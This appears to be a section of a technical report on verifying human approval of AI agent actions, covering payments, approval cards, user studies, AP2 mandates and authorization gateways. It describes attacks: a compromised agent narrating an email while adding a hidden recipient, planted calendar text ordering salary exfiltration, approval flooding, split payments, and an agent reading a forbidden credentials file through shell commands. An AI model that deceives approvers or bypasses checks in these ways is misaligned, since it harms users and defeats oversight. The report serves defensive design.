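The payment service could refuse any request that came without an inclusion proof. A relay could then no longer get a payment carried out while keeping it out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues similarly advise software users not to accept a signed statement unless they can find proof that a trusted service registered it. If the payment service also waited an hour between the log entry and the payment, someone watching the log would have time to object.

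The requirement would not stop the fraud on its own, because the tool server could register its altered request, obtain a genuine proof and send both to the payment service. The service would also need the person's signature on the account number, which would expose the change with or without a log entry. The inclusion proof adds evidence that the approval existed by a certain time and makes the approval hard to hide later. It does not prevent replay, since a relay can present the same entry and proof twice.

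Waiting for the log also takes time. Rekor v2 returns the inclusion proof when it accepts an entry, and Oversight Protocol's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2* recommends a timeout of at least 20 seconds. A wait that long is acceptable for an invoice but not for an agent that makes many small requests in a row.

A log outage would be a bigger problem. The payment service would have to stop all payments or make an exception, which an attacker could trigger by blocking access to the log. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), which uses Sigstore to sign descriptions of agents, may allow a publisher to proceed without a signature when the log is unavailable, and leaves each client to accept or reject the result. Schrock's draft on authorization receipts avoids this dependency on the log by leaving the log proof out of the evidence that an endpoint checks before acting.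 An endpoint that relies on this evidence can make the payment before the log has an entry for it.

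## Whether approvers see what they are signing

A log can preserve a person's signature, but not what the screen showed when they signed. Because signers cannot tell from a hash what they are approving, security engineers want the screen to show exactly what the signature covers, a property they call "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues explain that this property fails whenever the party that controls the display benefits from a mismatch. An AI agent is often that party, because it usually controls the chat window or terminal in which it asks for approval.

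A valid signature shows informed consent only if the screen displayed the real action and the approver understood it. Neither condition was met in the February 2025 cryptocurrency theft, then the largest on record.

### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving funds from an offline "cold" wallet to an internet-connected "hot" wallet. Three executives had to approve the transfer. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved it from his home in Singapore and learned half an hour later that the money was gone. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion.

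The Bybit executives used a web page from Safe, a company whose wallets require several people's approval. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz found in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the altered page worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money from its cold wallet. DL News reported that forensic investigators found no compromise of Bybit's own systems.

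In a post on X reproduced in NFTgators' *Bybit Suffers $1.46B Hack After ETH Cold Wallet is Compromised*, Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct destination on a page with Safe's genuine web address. But the message they signed was "to change the smart contract logic of our ETH cold wallet". A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and this one controlled the funds. By signing, the executives replaced it with the attackers' program, which let the attackers empty the wallet without further approval.

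At Bybit, the contract checked three genuine signatures over exactly the action it then carried out, so the approvals had the binding property that Agent Step-Up is designed to provide. But the proof for Agent Step-Up also assumes that the page requesting a signature shows the same action that the device signs, and the page at Bybit showed a different one. Requiring three approvers gave little protection because all three relied on the same altered page.

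Zhou signed with a Ledger hardware wallet, whose screen the attackers did not control. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he admitted he did not check the transaction on it first. Checking might not have saved the money. Rivas and colleagues displayed the genuine and altered requests side by side in a popular wallet program, and both consisted largely of data that people cannot read. The most important difference was in the field giving the type of operation, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type as the altered request in January. Some hardware wallets cannot display even these fields.

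CertiK compares the theft with that of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024. In both thefts, signers saw a legitimate transaction on the web page while their hardware wallets received a different one.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers compute the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the hash shown on the hardware wallet. This would reveal a substitution if the second computer hashed the intended transaction. But signers cannot tell from matching hashes what the transaction will do.

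Rivas and colleagues would have given Bybit a simpler contract that allowed only ordinary transfers, because a device can show those in readable form. They also suggest automatically checking transactions against fixed rules, which would work even when signers are careless. Their analysis implies that Safe's server had accepted signatures that did not match the transfer stored with them. Safe now rejects such mismatches, but attackers who control the page could still show signers a false description.

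### Cards written by the agent and cards made from the call

Kodathala and colleagues tested two kinds of card for showing an approver what action an agent is requesting. The agent writes the text on a narrated card. A trusted card, the kind Agent Step-Up displays, takes its text from the actual call and keeps the agent's explanation separate.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to a boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden recipient but describes only the email to the boss. The narrated card contains nothing suspicious, while the title of the trusted card lists both recipients.

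In the AgentDojo test, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. Attacks on the simulated approver that compared the card with the task succeeded 54 percent of the time with the narrated card and 3 percent of the time with the trusted card.

That approver was better than any person could be, because it already knew what the card for the right action should look like. The researchers also simulated an approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. The trusted card made no difference to this approver, and attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5 percent. A third simulated approver read only the important details and sometimes missed a change. It let through 6 percent of attacks with the full card and 20 percent when the card showed only the payee and amount. The shorter card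 did worse because it leaves out an email's text and extra recipients, where the harm may be.

Some agents already send their approval requests to a language model, so the researchers also tested 15 models from nine companies. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, each several times.

| | Narrated card | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models together | 30% | 98% |
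| Attacks refused, worst and best model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

All 15 models approved the email with the hidden copy when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read the trusted card.

Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers filled message bodies with text such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the trusted card but not in the agent's description. The model gave the placeholder as its reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the refusal rate would have been about 2 percent. The trusted card would still have caught 92 percent of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, so the flaw does not explain the improvement in catching attacks.

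The test's design accounts for part of the gap between the cards. In attacks with a hidden recipient or a false description, the agent's text contained no trace of the problem, and no model caught any of them from that text. When the agent's text repeated a suspicious lookalike web address, the models caught 96 percent from that text alone. The experiment therefore mainly shows that models use the relevant information when they have it. On the trusted card, the models did worst on attacks that visibly replaced one value with another, catching 88 percent, because some models accepted a plausible substitute. A wrong account number for Moreau Printing would be this kind of attack.

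None of these experiments involved people, and Kodathala and colleagues say their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks. Unlike a model, which processes the whole card every time, a person using a phone while standing in a queue may look only at the amount.

### What people approve

People did much worse than the models, even with accurate descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or refused every action in an agent's simulated day. Each prompt described the action truthfully in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Seven of the 18 actions exceeded what the user had requested, and participants approved them in 96 of 238 cases, or 40 percent.

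The approval rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Some of these approvals may have been informed. A person can reasonably accept $12 travel insurance they did not ask for, and in a simulation it costs them nothing. For this group, the outcomes matched the preferences participants had stated beforehand about 75 percent of the time. The 40 percent figure therefore measures how often people let an agent exceed its task, whether or not they understood the prompt. An endpoint could not tell from a signature alone whether they had understood it.

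*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much additional information helps approvers. The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
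|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding the exact arguments is the closest counterpart to Kodathala and colleagues' change to the card, and it reduced unsafe approvals by only 12 percentage points. With 20 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only because of earlier steps. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient look correct,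 so an accurate card for this call would not reveal the violation.

Organising the evidence around the combined effect seemed to help further, but the interval for the improvement over the log includes zero. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. People who saw the summary still approved seven of 40 requests in which the violation was visible in the call itself.

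People who are not expecting an attack may notice even less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised agents, had 303 people use them for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and then asked whether the participants had noticed anything unusual. Only 8.6 percent had when the sole warning was a notice at the start, compared with 20.0 percent when a reminder appeared beside every response and 25.0 percent when an alert interrupted them if the agent's output was suspicious.

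The study measured suspicion, not approval of specific actions. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain. Still, all three rates are low, and most people noticed nothing even when an alert appeared at the right moment.

Cryptocurrency users often sign without understanding the request. Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people for *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, and 78 percent said they checked the amount and 71 percent the recipient's address. Someone who checked only those details would have found nothing wrong on Bybit's altered page. In a second exercise with 30 people, 40 percent were willing to sign a phishing request, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary login. Another request asked for unlimited permission to spend their funds, and 40 percent were willing to grant it,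 although participants rated it the riskiest of the eight requests they saw.

Qin and Duan then built a prototype that explains signing requests in plain language. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used an ordinary wallet screen. Such an explanation would not have helped at Bybit if it had appeared on the page the attackers controlled, so a trusted display still matters.

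### Payments, shell commands and code

For payments, a faithful display may be enough, because a payment has few important details and a card can show all of them. The person can compare the account number with the invoice. Rivas and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they recommend a contract limited to ordinary transfers. Still, comparing long account numbers is tedious, and a wrong one looks as plausible as the right one.

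A shell command is much harder to judge because its effect can depend on files and programs that the card does not show. Agent Step-Up flags commands that contain embedded code, but the flag does not show what the code does. In one of Breckenridge and colleagues' experiments, a rule barred a coding agent from opening a credentials file, but the agent read it through shell commands instead. An approver would have had to work out which file those commands would read.

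Code changes can be longer still, and may do no harm until someone runs the program weeks later. Technical knowledge does not clearly solve the problem. When an agent in Li and colleagues' study recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed anything unusual, compared with 8.1 percent of other participants. In a task about judging code quality, 9.1 percent of the professionals and 13.5 percent of the others noticed something. The groups were small, so the professionals may not be worse at noticing. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's work and trusted the process that produced it.

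Software could show approvers the consequences of an action they cannot read. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's instructions. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people. Participants in their study saw only correct summaries, so they have not yet tested whether people would notice a wrong one.

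The alternative is to restrict the agent to operations that a card can describe, but this would make it less useful for programming. If an organisation allows arbitrary commands, the endpoint should not treat a signature as evidence that the signer knew what the command would do.

### Evidence that would settle the question

No published study has yet compared people's approval decisions on narrated and trusted cards for the same agent actions. Kodathala and colleagues call a user study the natural next step. A decisive one would randomly assign people to one of the two kinds of card and include payments, emails, shell commands and code changes. Before deciding, participants would state what they expected the action to do. Their answers would distinguish people who misunderstood a request from people who understood and wanted it, which Yan's approval counts cannot do.

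The requests would also have to resemble real work. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, and people who see attacks that often probably check more carefully than someone who approves hundreds of legitimate actions between attacks. Making attacks rare requires a much larger study. If each participant saw only one, researchers would need about 200 people per group, compared with Hossain and colleagues' 20, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in wrongful approvals from 20 to 10 percent. Some participants should be people who approve payments or code for a living, since volunteers in a simulation lose nothing by being careless.

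Suppose people with trusted cards refused nearly every payment to a wrong payee, but approved harmful commands about as often as people who read the agent's description. Payment services could then treat a signature as good evidence of informed consent, while systems that run commands would have to limit which commands an agent can request.

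## Approving each action or granting limits in advance

If a person signs every action, the endpoint can match each request to a signature. But if the agent makes hundreds of tool calls a day, the person has to make hundreds of decisions. The alternative is a standing grant, which permits in advance any action within stated limits, such as payments of up to 500 euros to three named suppliers. The person decides only once, but an attacker who controls a relay can then choose any action the grant allows.

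The argument for approving each action separately is that it leaves almost nothing open for a relay to change. Nobody has to predict what the task will require, because the person decides after the payee and amount are known. A careless approval also does less harm because it authorizes only one action. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, a careless grant let later attacks through as well.

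Standing grants let an agent act when the person is asleep or busy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying up to $1,000 of concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. A payment service also checks the hundredth payment against the limits as strictly as the first, while a person approving each payment may become less careful.

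The choice therefore depends on how well people stay attentive while approving each action and on whether anyone can write narrow limits before the task begins. Most recent designs offer both methods.

### What a person signs under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two signed statements, called mandates, for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the person is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or account. It goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Both mandates contain a hash of the same checkout,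 so nobody can apply a payment approved for one purchase to another.

If the person is present, the purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, such as a wallet app, which may not use a language model.
3. The person reviews the final purchase and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
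4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant verifies that the person approved the checkout it issued, and its processor verifies that the token belongs to that checkout.

If the person will be absent, they sign "open" mandates before any checkout exists. These contain the agent's public key and limits instead of final details. The limits can cover the merchants and items, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds permitted payees, a range for each amount, a total budget, and the frequency and dates of payments. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a final pair of mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the purchase against the checkout limits, and the credential provider and network check the payment against the spending limits. If a merchant or credential provider can't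 resolve a limit, it can return an error that brings the person back to approve the final purchase.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop planted text from hijacking an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the limits to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded".

Two parts of the design weaken that claim. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign mandates with its own key after obtaining consent on its own screen. The payment service must then rely on the company's assertion that a person agreed, and an attacker who took over the company's signing system could sign mandates for any of its customers. AP2 also prohibits the agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, but a hostile agent would ignore this rule. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse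 overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

Correct signatures may not show what the user wanted. Aviv and colleagues argue, in an analysis of AP2 cited by Kodathala and colleagues, that a transaction with valid mandates can still differ from the user's intent.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced a similar design, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a joint effort with Google that is aligned with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft numbered 0.1, divides the evidence into layers:

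| Layer | Who signs | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The key on the person's device | About a year |
| 2, person present | The person's device | The final purchase | About 15 minutes |
| 2, person absent | The person's device | The limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only if the person is absent | The agent | The final purchase, in separate records for the network and the merchant | About 5 minutes |

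Verifiable Intent always requires a signature from the person's device, whereas AP2 also accepts one from the agent provider. Verifiable Intent also specifies a range for how long a grant lasts, but AP2 only recommends the shortest period that allows the agent to finish.

Verifiable Intent lets software enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informative. If someone asks for a blue tennis racket under $300 from a particular shop, the software can enforce the shop and the price limit but not the colour.

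According to Fourez, merchants can use the record to judge whether they need extra confirmation. Interrupting a purchase to get it may lose the sale but may also prevent a disputed charge.

Circumstances can also change after the person signs. An individual draft on the IETF's website would add conditions that the agent must prove are met at the time of payment, for example that the source of funds still meets the terms of the original grant.

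### The invoice under both methods

The person could pay the 480-euro invoice through AP2 only if Moreau Printing accepted AP2 payments and signed a checkout for that amount. AP2's documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition, so the example assumes a card payment. The payment mandate identifies the payee by a merchant identifier, a name and optionally a website, but has no field for the account number that the tool server changed in the original example. The person therefore relies on whoever links Moreau Printing's identifier to its bank account.

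As with Agent Step-Up, the person's signature exposes any change of payee made after signing. But if the tool server changes the payee before then, the person has to notice the wrong merchant on the trusted surface.

A 30-day grant might cover three suppliers, including Moreau Printing, with limits of 500 euros per payment and 1,000 euros in total. A hostile tool server could not use this grant on its own because it doesn't have the agent's key, but a hostile orchestrator probably could. The table shows what such an orchestrator could still decide.

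| Decision | Person signed this payment | Person signed the 30-day grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Moreau Printing only | Any of the three suppliers |
| How much | 480 euros | Up to 500 euros, if the supplier has signed a checkout for that amount |
| What it buys | The checkout the person saw | Anything those suppliers sell, unless the grant lists the items |
| How many payments | One, if the payment companies refuse repeats | Several, up to 1,000 euros if somebody keeps the total |
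| When | Until the approval expires | At any time in the 30 days |
| Whether to pay at all | It can block the payment | It can block the payment |

A thief gains little from this grant unless he controls one of the suppliers, although he could order unwanted printing. If the grant named no payees, he could register as a merchant, sign his own checkout and collect the full 1,000 euros. The list of payees therefore matters more than the maximum amount for preventing theft, but it is also the hardest part to write in advance if the task is to find a new supplier.

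### How people respond to many requests

The most detailed data on real approvals come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

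The same article reports a more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

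The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have worked differently from the rest, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most permission requests with its classifier, which it did for many customers from 14 August. Even so, the refusal rate was only 13.6 percent, so real users could refuse several times as often and still approve many dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

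Many users also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off, and 62 percent of users have at some point turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. These users have in effect replaced separate approvals with standing grants much broader than a careful designer would write.

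Payments may differ because someone who pays ten invoices a month sees far fewer approval requests than a programmer, and a payee and an amount are easier to check than a command. AP2's and Mastercard's documents contain no comparable figures for agent payments.

An attacker can also create fatigue by sending request after request until the person approves one. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this flooding against an approver who sometimes overlooks details. The attack succeeded every time without limits on requests, and 45 to 60 percent of the time with them. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, and the 95 percent interval for the default settings runs from 39 to 78 percent. The researchers chose how often the simulated approver makes mistakes, so the figures don't predict how people would behave.

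Existing software offers little protection against flooding. The researchers were able to check seven agent frameworks for a limit on the number of waiting requests, and none had one. In five of them, the model created 20 waiting requests in a single turn.

### Rate limits

Agent Step-Up allows one waiting request per session and six calls a minute. It merges identical requests and blocks the agent after three refusals.

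These rules reduce the attacker's number of tries but do not make the person more accurate. If an approver misses a wrong request with probability *m*, and the chance is the same each time, an attacker who gets *n* tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

The researchers assume that an approver has a 20 percent chance of missing a small change to an email address. At that rate, an attacker who makes three tries has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the approver could miss no more than about 1.7 percent of wrong requests. Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent, so an attacker would usually need only one try against them.

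### Cumulative limits

Small payments can avoid approval if the system asks only about large ones. In the simulations, splitting a large payment into pieces below the threshold succeeded every time under every approval method, but it never succeeded when there was a limit on the combined total. Agent Step-Up's default limit is five actions or $200 in ten minutes, counting everything the user's agents do except reading. Going over the limit requires a new approval, even if the person has already granted permission for similar actions.

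A spending limit over a short period restricts the speed of a theft more than its size. An attacker who stayed just under $200 every ten minutes could take nearly $28,800 in a day if no other rule stopped them. Agent Step-Up can also require approval for the first payment to any recipient, which would stop most thieves much earlier. A budget for the whole life of a grant, as in AP2, limits the total.

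But someone has to keep a running total of the payments. AP2's budget check compares the budget with the sum of the new payment and all earlier ones, and a signature alone cannot supply that history. When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's sample software without a stored total, the check passed two payments that were each below the budget but together exceeded it. If the orchestrator kept the total, an attacker who controlled the orchestrator could report that nothing had been spent.

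Two payment companies that accept the same grant could also each keep a separate spending total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a possible remedy from EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments. A shared service would track each mandate, including recurring purchases and cumulative spending. Every company would then have the same total, but payments under such grants would depend on that service being available and trustworthy.

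AP2 defines its amount range in cents, but the accompanying example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program wrote a limit in cents and another read it as euros, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

### Grants that fix everything else

When a person uses Agent Step-Up's option to allow similar actions, the gateway writes the grant, not the agent. The gateway can leave only the amount and free text open, each with a maximum, and it fixes everything else, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. The grant covers only one tool in one session and has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

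If the person approved 480 euros to Moreau Printing this way, the agent could pay the company again, up to the signed limits, but could not pay anyone else. Kodathala and colleagues proved that payments under such a grant stay within the approved tool, recipient and amount, given the same three assumptions as their other proofs. The proof doesn't cover free text, so an agent with permission to email an accountant could send the accountant confidential information in a later message.

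These grants also save work only when actions repeat within a session. None of the users' tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark repeats a similar action, so the grants did not change the number of requests. Someone who pays the same suppliers every month would usually need a new grant each time, because each grant covers a single session.

### Actions that never need approval

No approval method can stop an action that the system's policy allows without approval. In one simulation, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to store something in its memory. The policy allowed the action based on this claim, so the attack succeeded under every approval method.

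Kodathala and colleagues also simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each approval request makes the person more likely to approve the next. With their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35 percent when it asked about every action, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Actions that this last policy allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 points. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation does not identify a best policy, but it does show that reducing requests can shift risk to the actions allowed without approval.

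Some companies have tried to divide actions by risk. Before Anthropic released its classifier, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a tool that had a small model review each action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says the tool approved routine actions automatically, about 90 percent of the time, and sent sensitive ones to a person. This is a sensible way to catch an honest agent's mistakes. It protects against a hostile orchestrator only if the orchestrator cannot skip the review or choose which actions count as routine.

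### Data that would settle the choice

A payment service could randomly assign willing customers to approve every payment, to grant limits with fixed payees, or to grant limits with open payees. It would compare the money lost to unintended payees, the tasks customers abandoned and the time they spent on approvals. Because fraud is rare, detecting a fall from ten to five fraudulent payments per 10,000 would take about 47,000 payments in each group, and more if a few customers accounted for most of the payments.

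The service could measure attention faster with test requests. With customers' consent, it could occasionally show them a request with the wrong payee, without ever carrying it out, and record how often they refuse it depending on the number of genuine requests that week. If customers caught nearly all the test requests at ten payments a month but few at ten a day, services could require approval for each payment at low volumes and rely on grants above that.

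The service should also publish the limits people choose. Claude Code users often wrote rules that allowed nearly everything, and customers who find it tedious to list suppliers might not restrict who can be paid. In that case, losses under carefully written grants would be a poor guide to losses in ordinary use.

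## Which component should check the authorization

Some component has to compare each request with what a person signed, whether that was a single payment or a month's limits. That component could be the orchestrator, a gateway on a separate machine or the endpoint. The orchestrator has the most information about the task, but an attacker may control it or send requests around it. The endpoint receives every request before the request takes effect, but it usually has no information about the task. A gateway falls between the two in how much information it has about the task and how easily an attacker can bypass it.

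### One email and six places to check it

Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. In one calendar invitation, an outsider has written instructions for the agent to email the user's salary details to an external address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send the email. In their preferred design, a check refuses both actions because the user delegated only reading the calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text, so it does not have to recognise the text as malicious.

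The result depends on where the check runs.

| Where the check runs | What it can establish about the email | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | A sub-agent may call the email tool by another route |
| In the orchestrator | The user's request, and which text led to the email | A call can go around the orchestrator |
| In a wrapper around the email tool | The recipient is outside the company | It cannot distinguish this email from one the user wanted |
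| In a gateway before the mail service | The token is valid and the recipient is external | Unless the token records the delegation, it must refuse all external email or allow this one |
| In a sandbox around the agent | Which files, networks and programs the agent uses | It cannot judge whether an email fits the task |
| In the mail service | Who holds the credential and what that holder may do | It often has no information about the user or the task |

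Only the orchestrator has enough information to refuse this email for the right reason. But a call can bypass the orchestrator, and only the mail service can guarantee that it will refuse such a call. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. They reached this recommendation by reasoning and did not test it on a running system.

This advice suits an uncompromised orchestrator misled by planted text. An attacker who controls the orchestrator also controls its record of where each piece of data came from, and could label the outsider's request as the user's. As with log entries, the payment service would still need the user's own signature on the account number.

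### A gateway on another machine

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, moves the check to a gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Kodathala argues that a permission check inside the agent's own process is compromised along with that process. The gateway works as follows:

1. The user's software authenticates each message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The calculation covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time.
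2. The gateway verifies the message and records its sender as the session's active user.
3. The agent has to include the identifier of the latest verified message with every tool call.
4. The gateway applies the active user's policy, which can limit tools, file paths, web addresses, recipients and the number of calls.
5. It allows or refuses the call and adds the decision to its log.

Text in a document can claim to come from the owner, but it cannot change which user the gateway has verified.

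Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from a published study of agents. The 14 models that completed the test refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which forbids the caller from using those tools. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that models differ widely in what they refuse than that the policy would suit a real company.

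Kodathala used nine other cases to measure how much identifying the sender helps. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone other than the owner asked for an action that the owner was allowed to request, so the arguments alone could not show that the request should be blocked. Kodathala rebuilt the arguments-only version from another system's published design and did not run that system's code.

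The gateway's check on payees is the most relevant to the invoice. In the banking part of AgentDojo, a list of known payees and other limits on arguments blocked all seven calls the attacker wanted. The list also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100 to 80 percent for both models tested. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so on this benchmark the gateway made the agents less useful without reducing successful attacks.

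If Moreau Printing were on the list, the gateway would block a hostile orchestrator from paying anyone not on it. The orchestrator could still pay the wrong supplier on the list, because the person's message, "pay the Moreau Printing invoice", authenticates the person but not the account number. Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up partly to fill this gap.

### The gateway as a relay

A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. By default, aiAuthZ returns only a verdict and leaves the agent's software to carry out permitted calls, so an orchestrator with its own credential for the payment service could make a payment that aiAuthZ had refused.

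Kodathala offers three remedies. A program can scan the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy, which Agent Step-Up also uses, is to keep all credentials on the gateway, so an agent that bypasses it has none to present.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to accounts and other resources that an agent obtains while it works. A broker keeps the real credential and gives the agent a handle that works only through the broker. Each protected use consumes a single-use permit.

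Giving the gateway the credentials for every service behind it prevents bypassing, but also makes the gateway a more valuable target. The gateway is itself a relay, and an attacker who controls it can send the payment service any request those credentials permit. In aiAuthZ, the attacker could also forge messages from any user, because the gateway has the users' secret keys. Kodathala states that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design, and that its records would not convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. The thefts from LiteLLM show that attackers target components that collect credentials.

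This is a strong objection to treating a gateway's approval as end-to-end authorization, but a gateway can still improve security. A company with 20 tool servers could concentrate on protecting one machine, and aiAuthZ's decisions do not depend on a language model, which planted text could manipulate. Attestation could show which code the gateway runs. Even with these protections, the payment service could not verify that a person approved the payment, so it would still have to trust the gateway.

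### Decisions that go out of date

A gateway's decision can also be out of date by the time the service acts on it. If the person cancels a grant just after the gateway has approved a payment under it, the payment service would still go ahead with the payment.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway with adapters for many kinds of existing service, but considers the design strongest when the service takes part in the check. The approval then specifies which version of the authorization records must still be in force. The service compares that version with the current one and carries out the action in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw permission in between. In the example, cancelling the grant would change the version, so the payment would fail.

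Only the payment service controls the moment of payment, so only its check can catch a grant that was cancelled after the earlier checks. But the service has to get the current version of the authorization from a system that keeps the records, and an attacker who controlled that system could keep a cancelled grant in force.

### A zero-knowledge proof that a request satisfies a policy

Sometimes the policy depends on information that the endpoint should not have. For example, a company might set a different spending limit for each employee and not want its suppliers' payment services to learn those limits. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes using such proofs to show that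 an agent's request satisfies a policy.

In their prototype, the agent publishes an identifier *id*, a hash *h* of its planned actions, a nonce and a time. It keeps private a secret key *sk*, a random value *ρ*, the plan itself and the attributes that the policy examines. The proof is meant to establish three facts:

*id* = Poseidon(*sk*, *ρ*)

*h* = SHA-256(*plan*)

*P*(*attributes*, *plan*) = 1

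Poseidon is a hash function designed for such proofs, and *P* equals 1 when the plan satisfies the policy. A gateway checks the proof and separately confirms that the nonce is new and the time is acceptable. The proof should fail if someone attaches it to another agent or plan.

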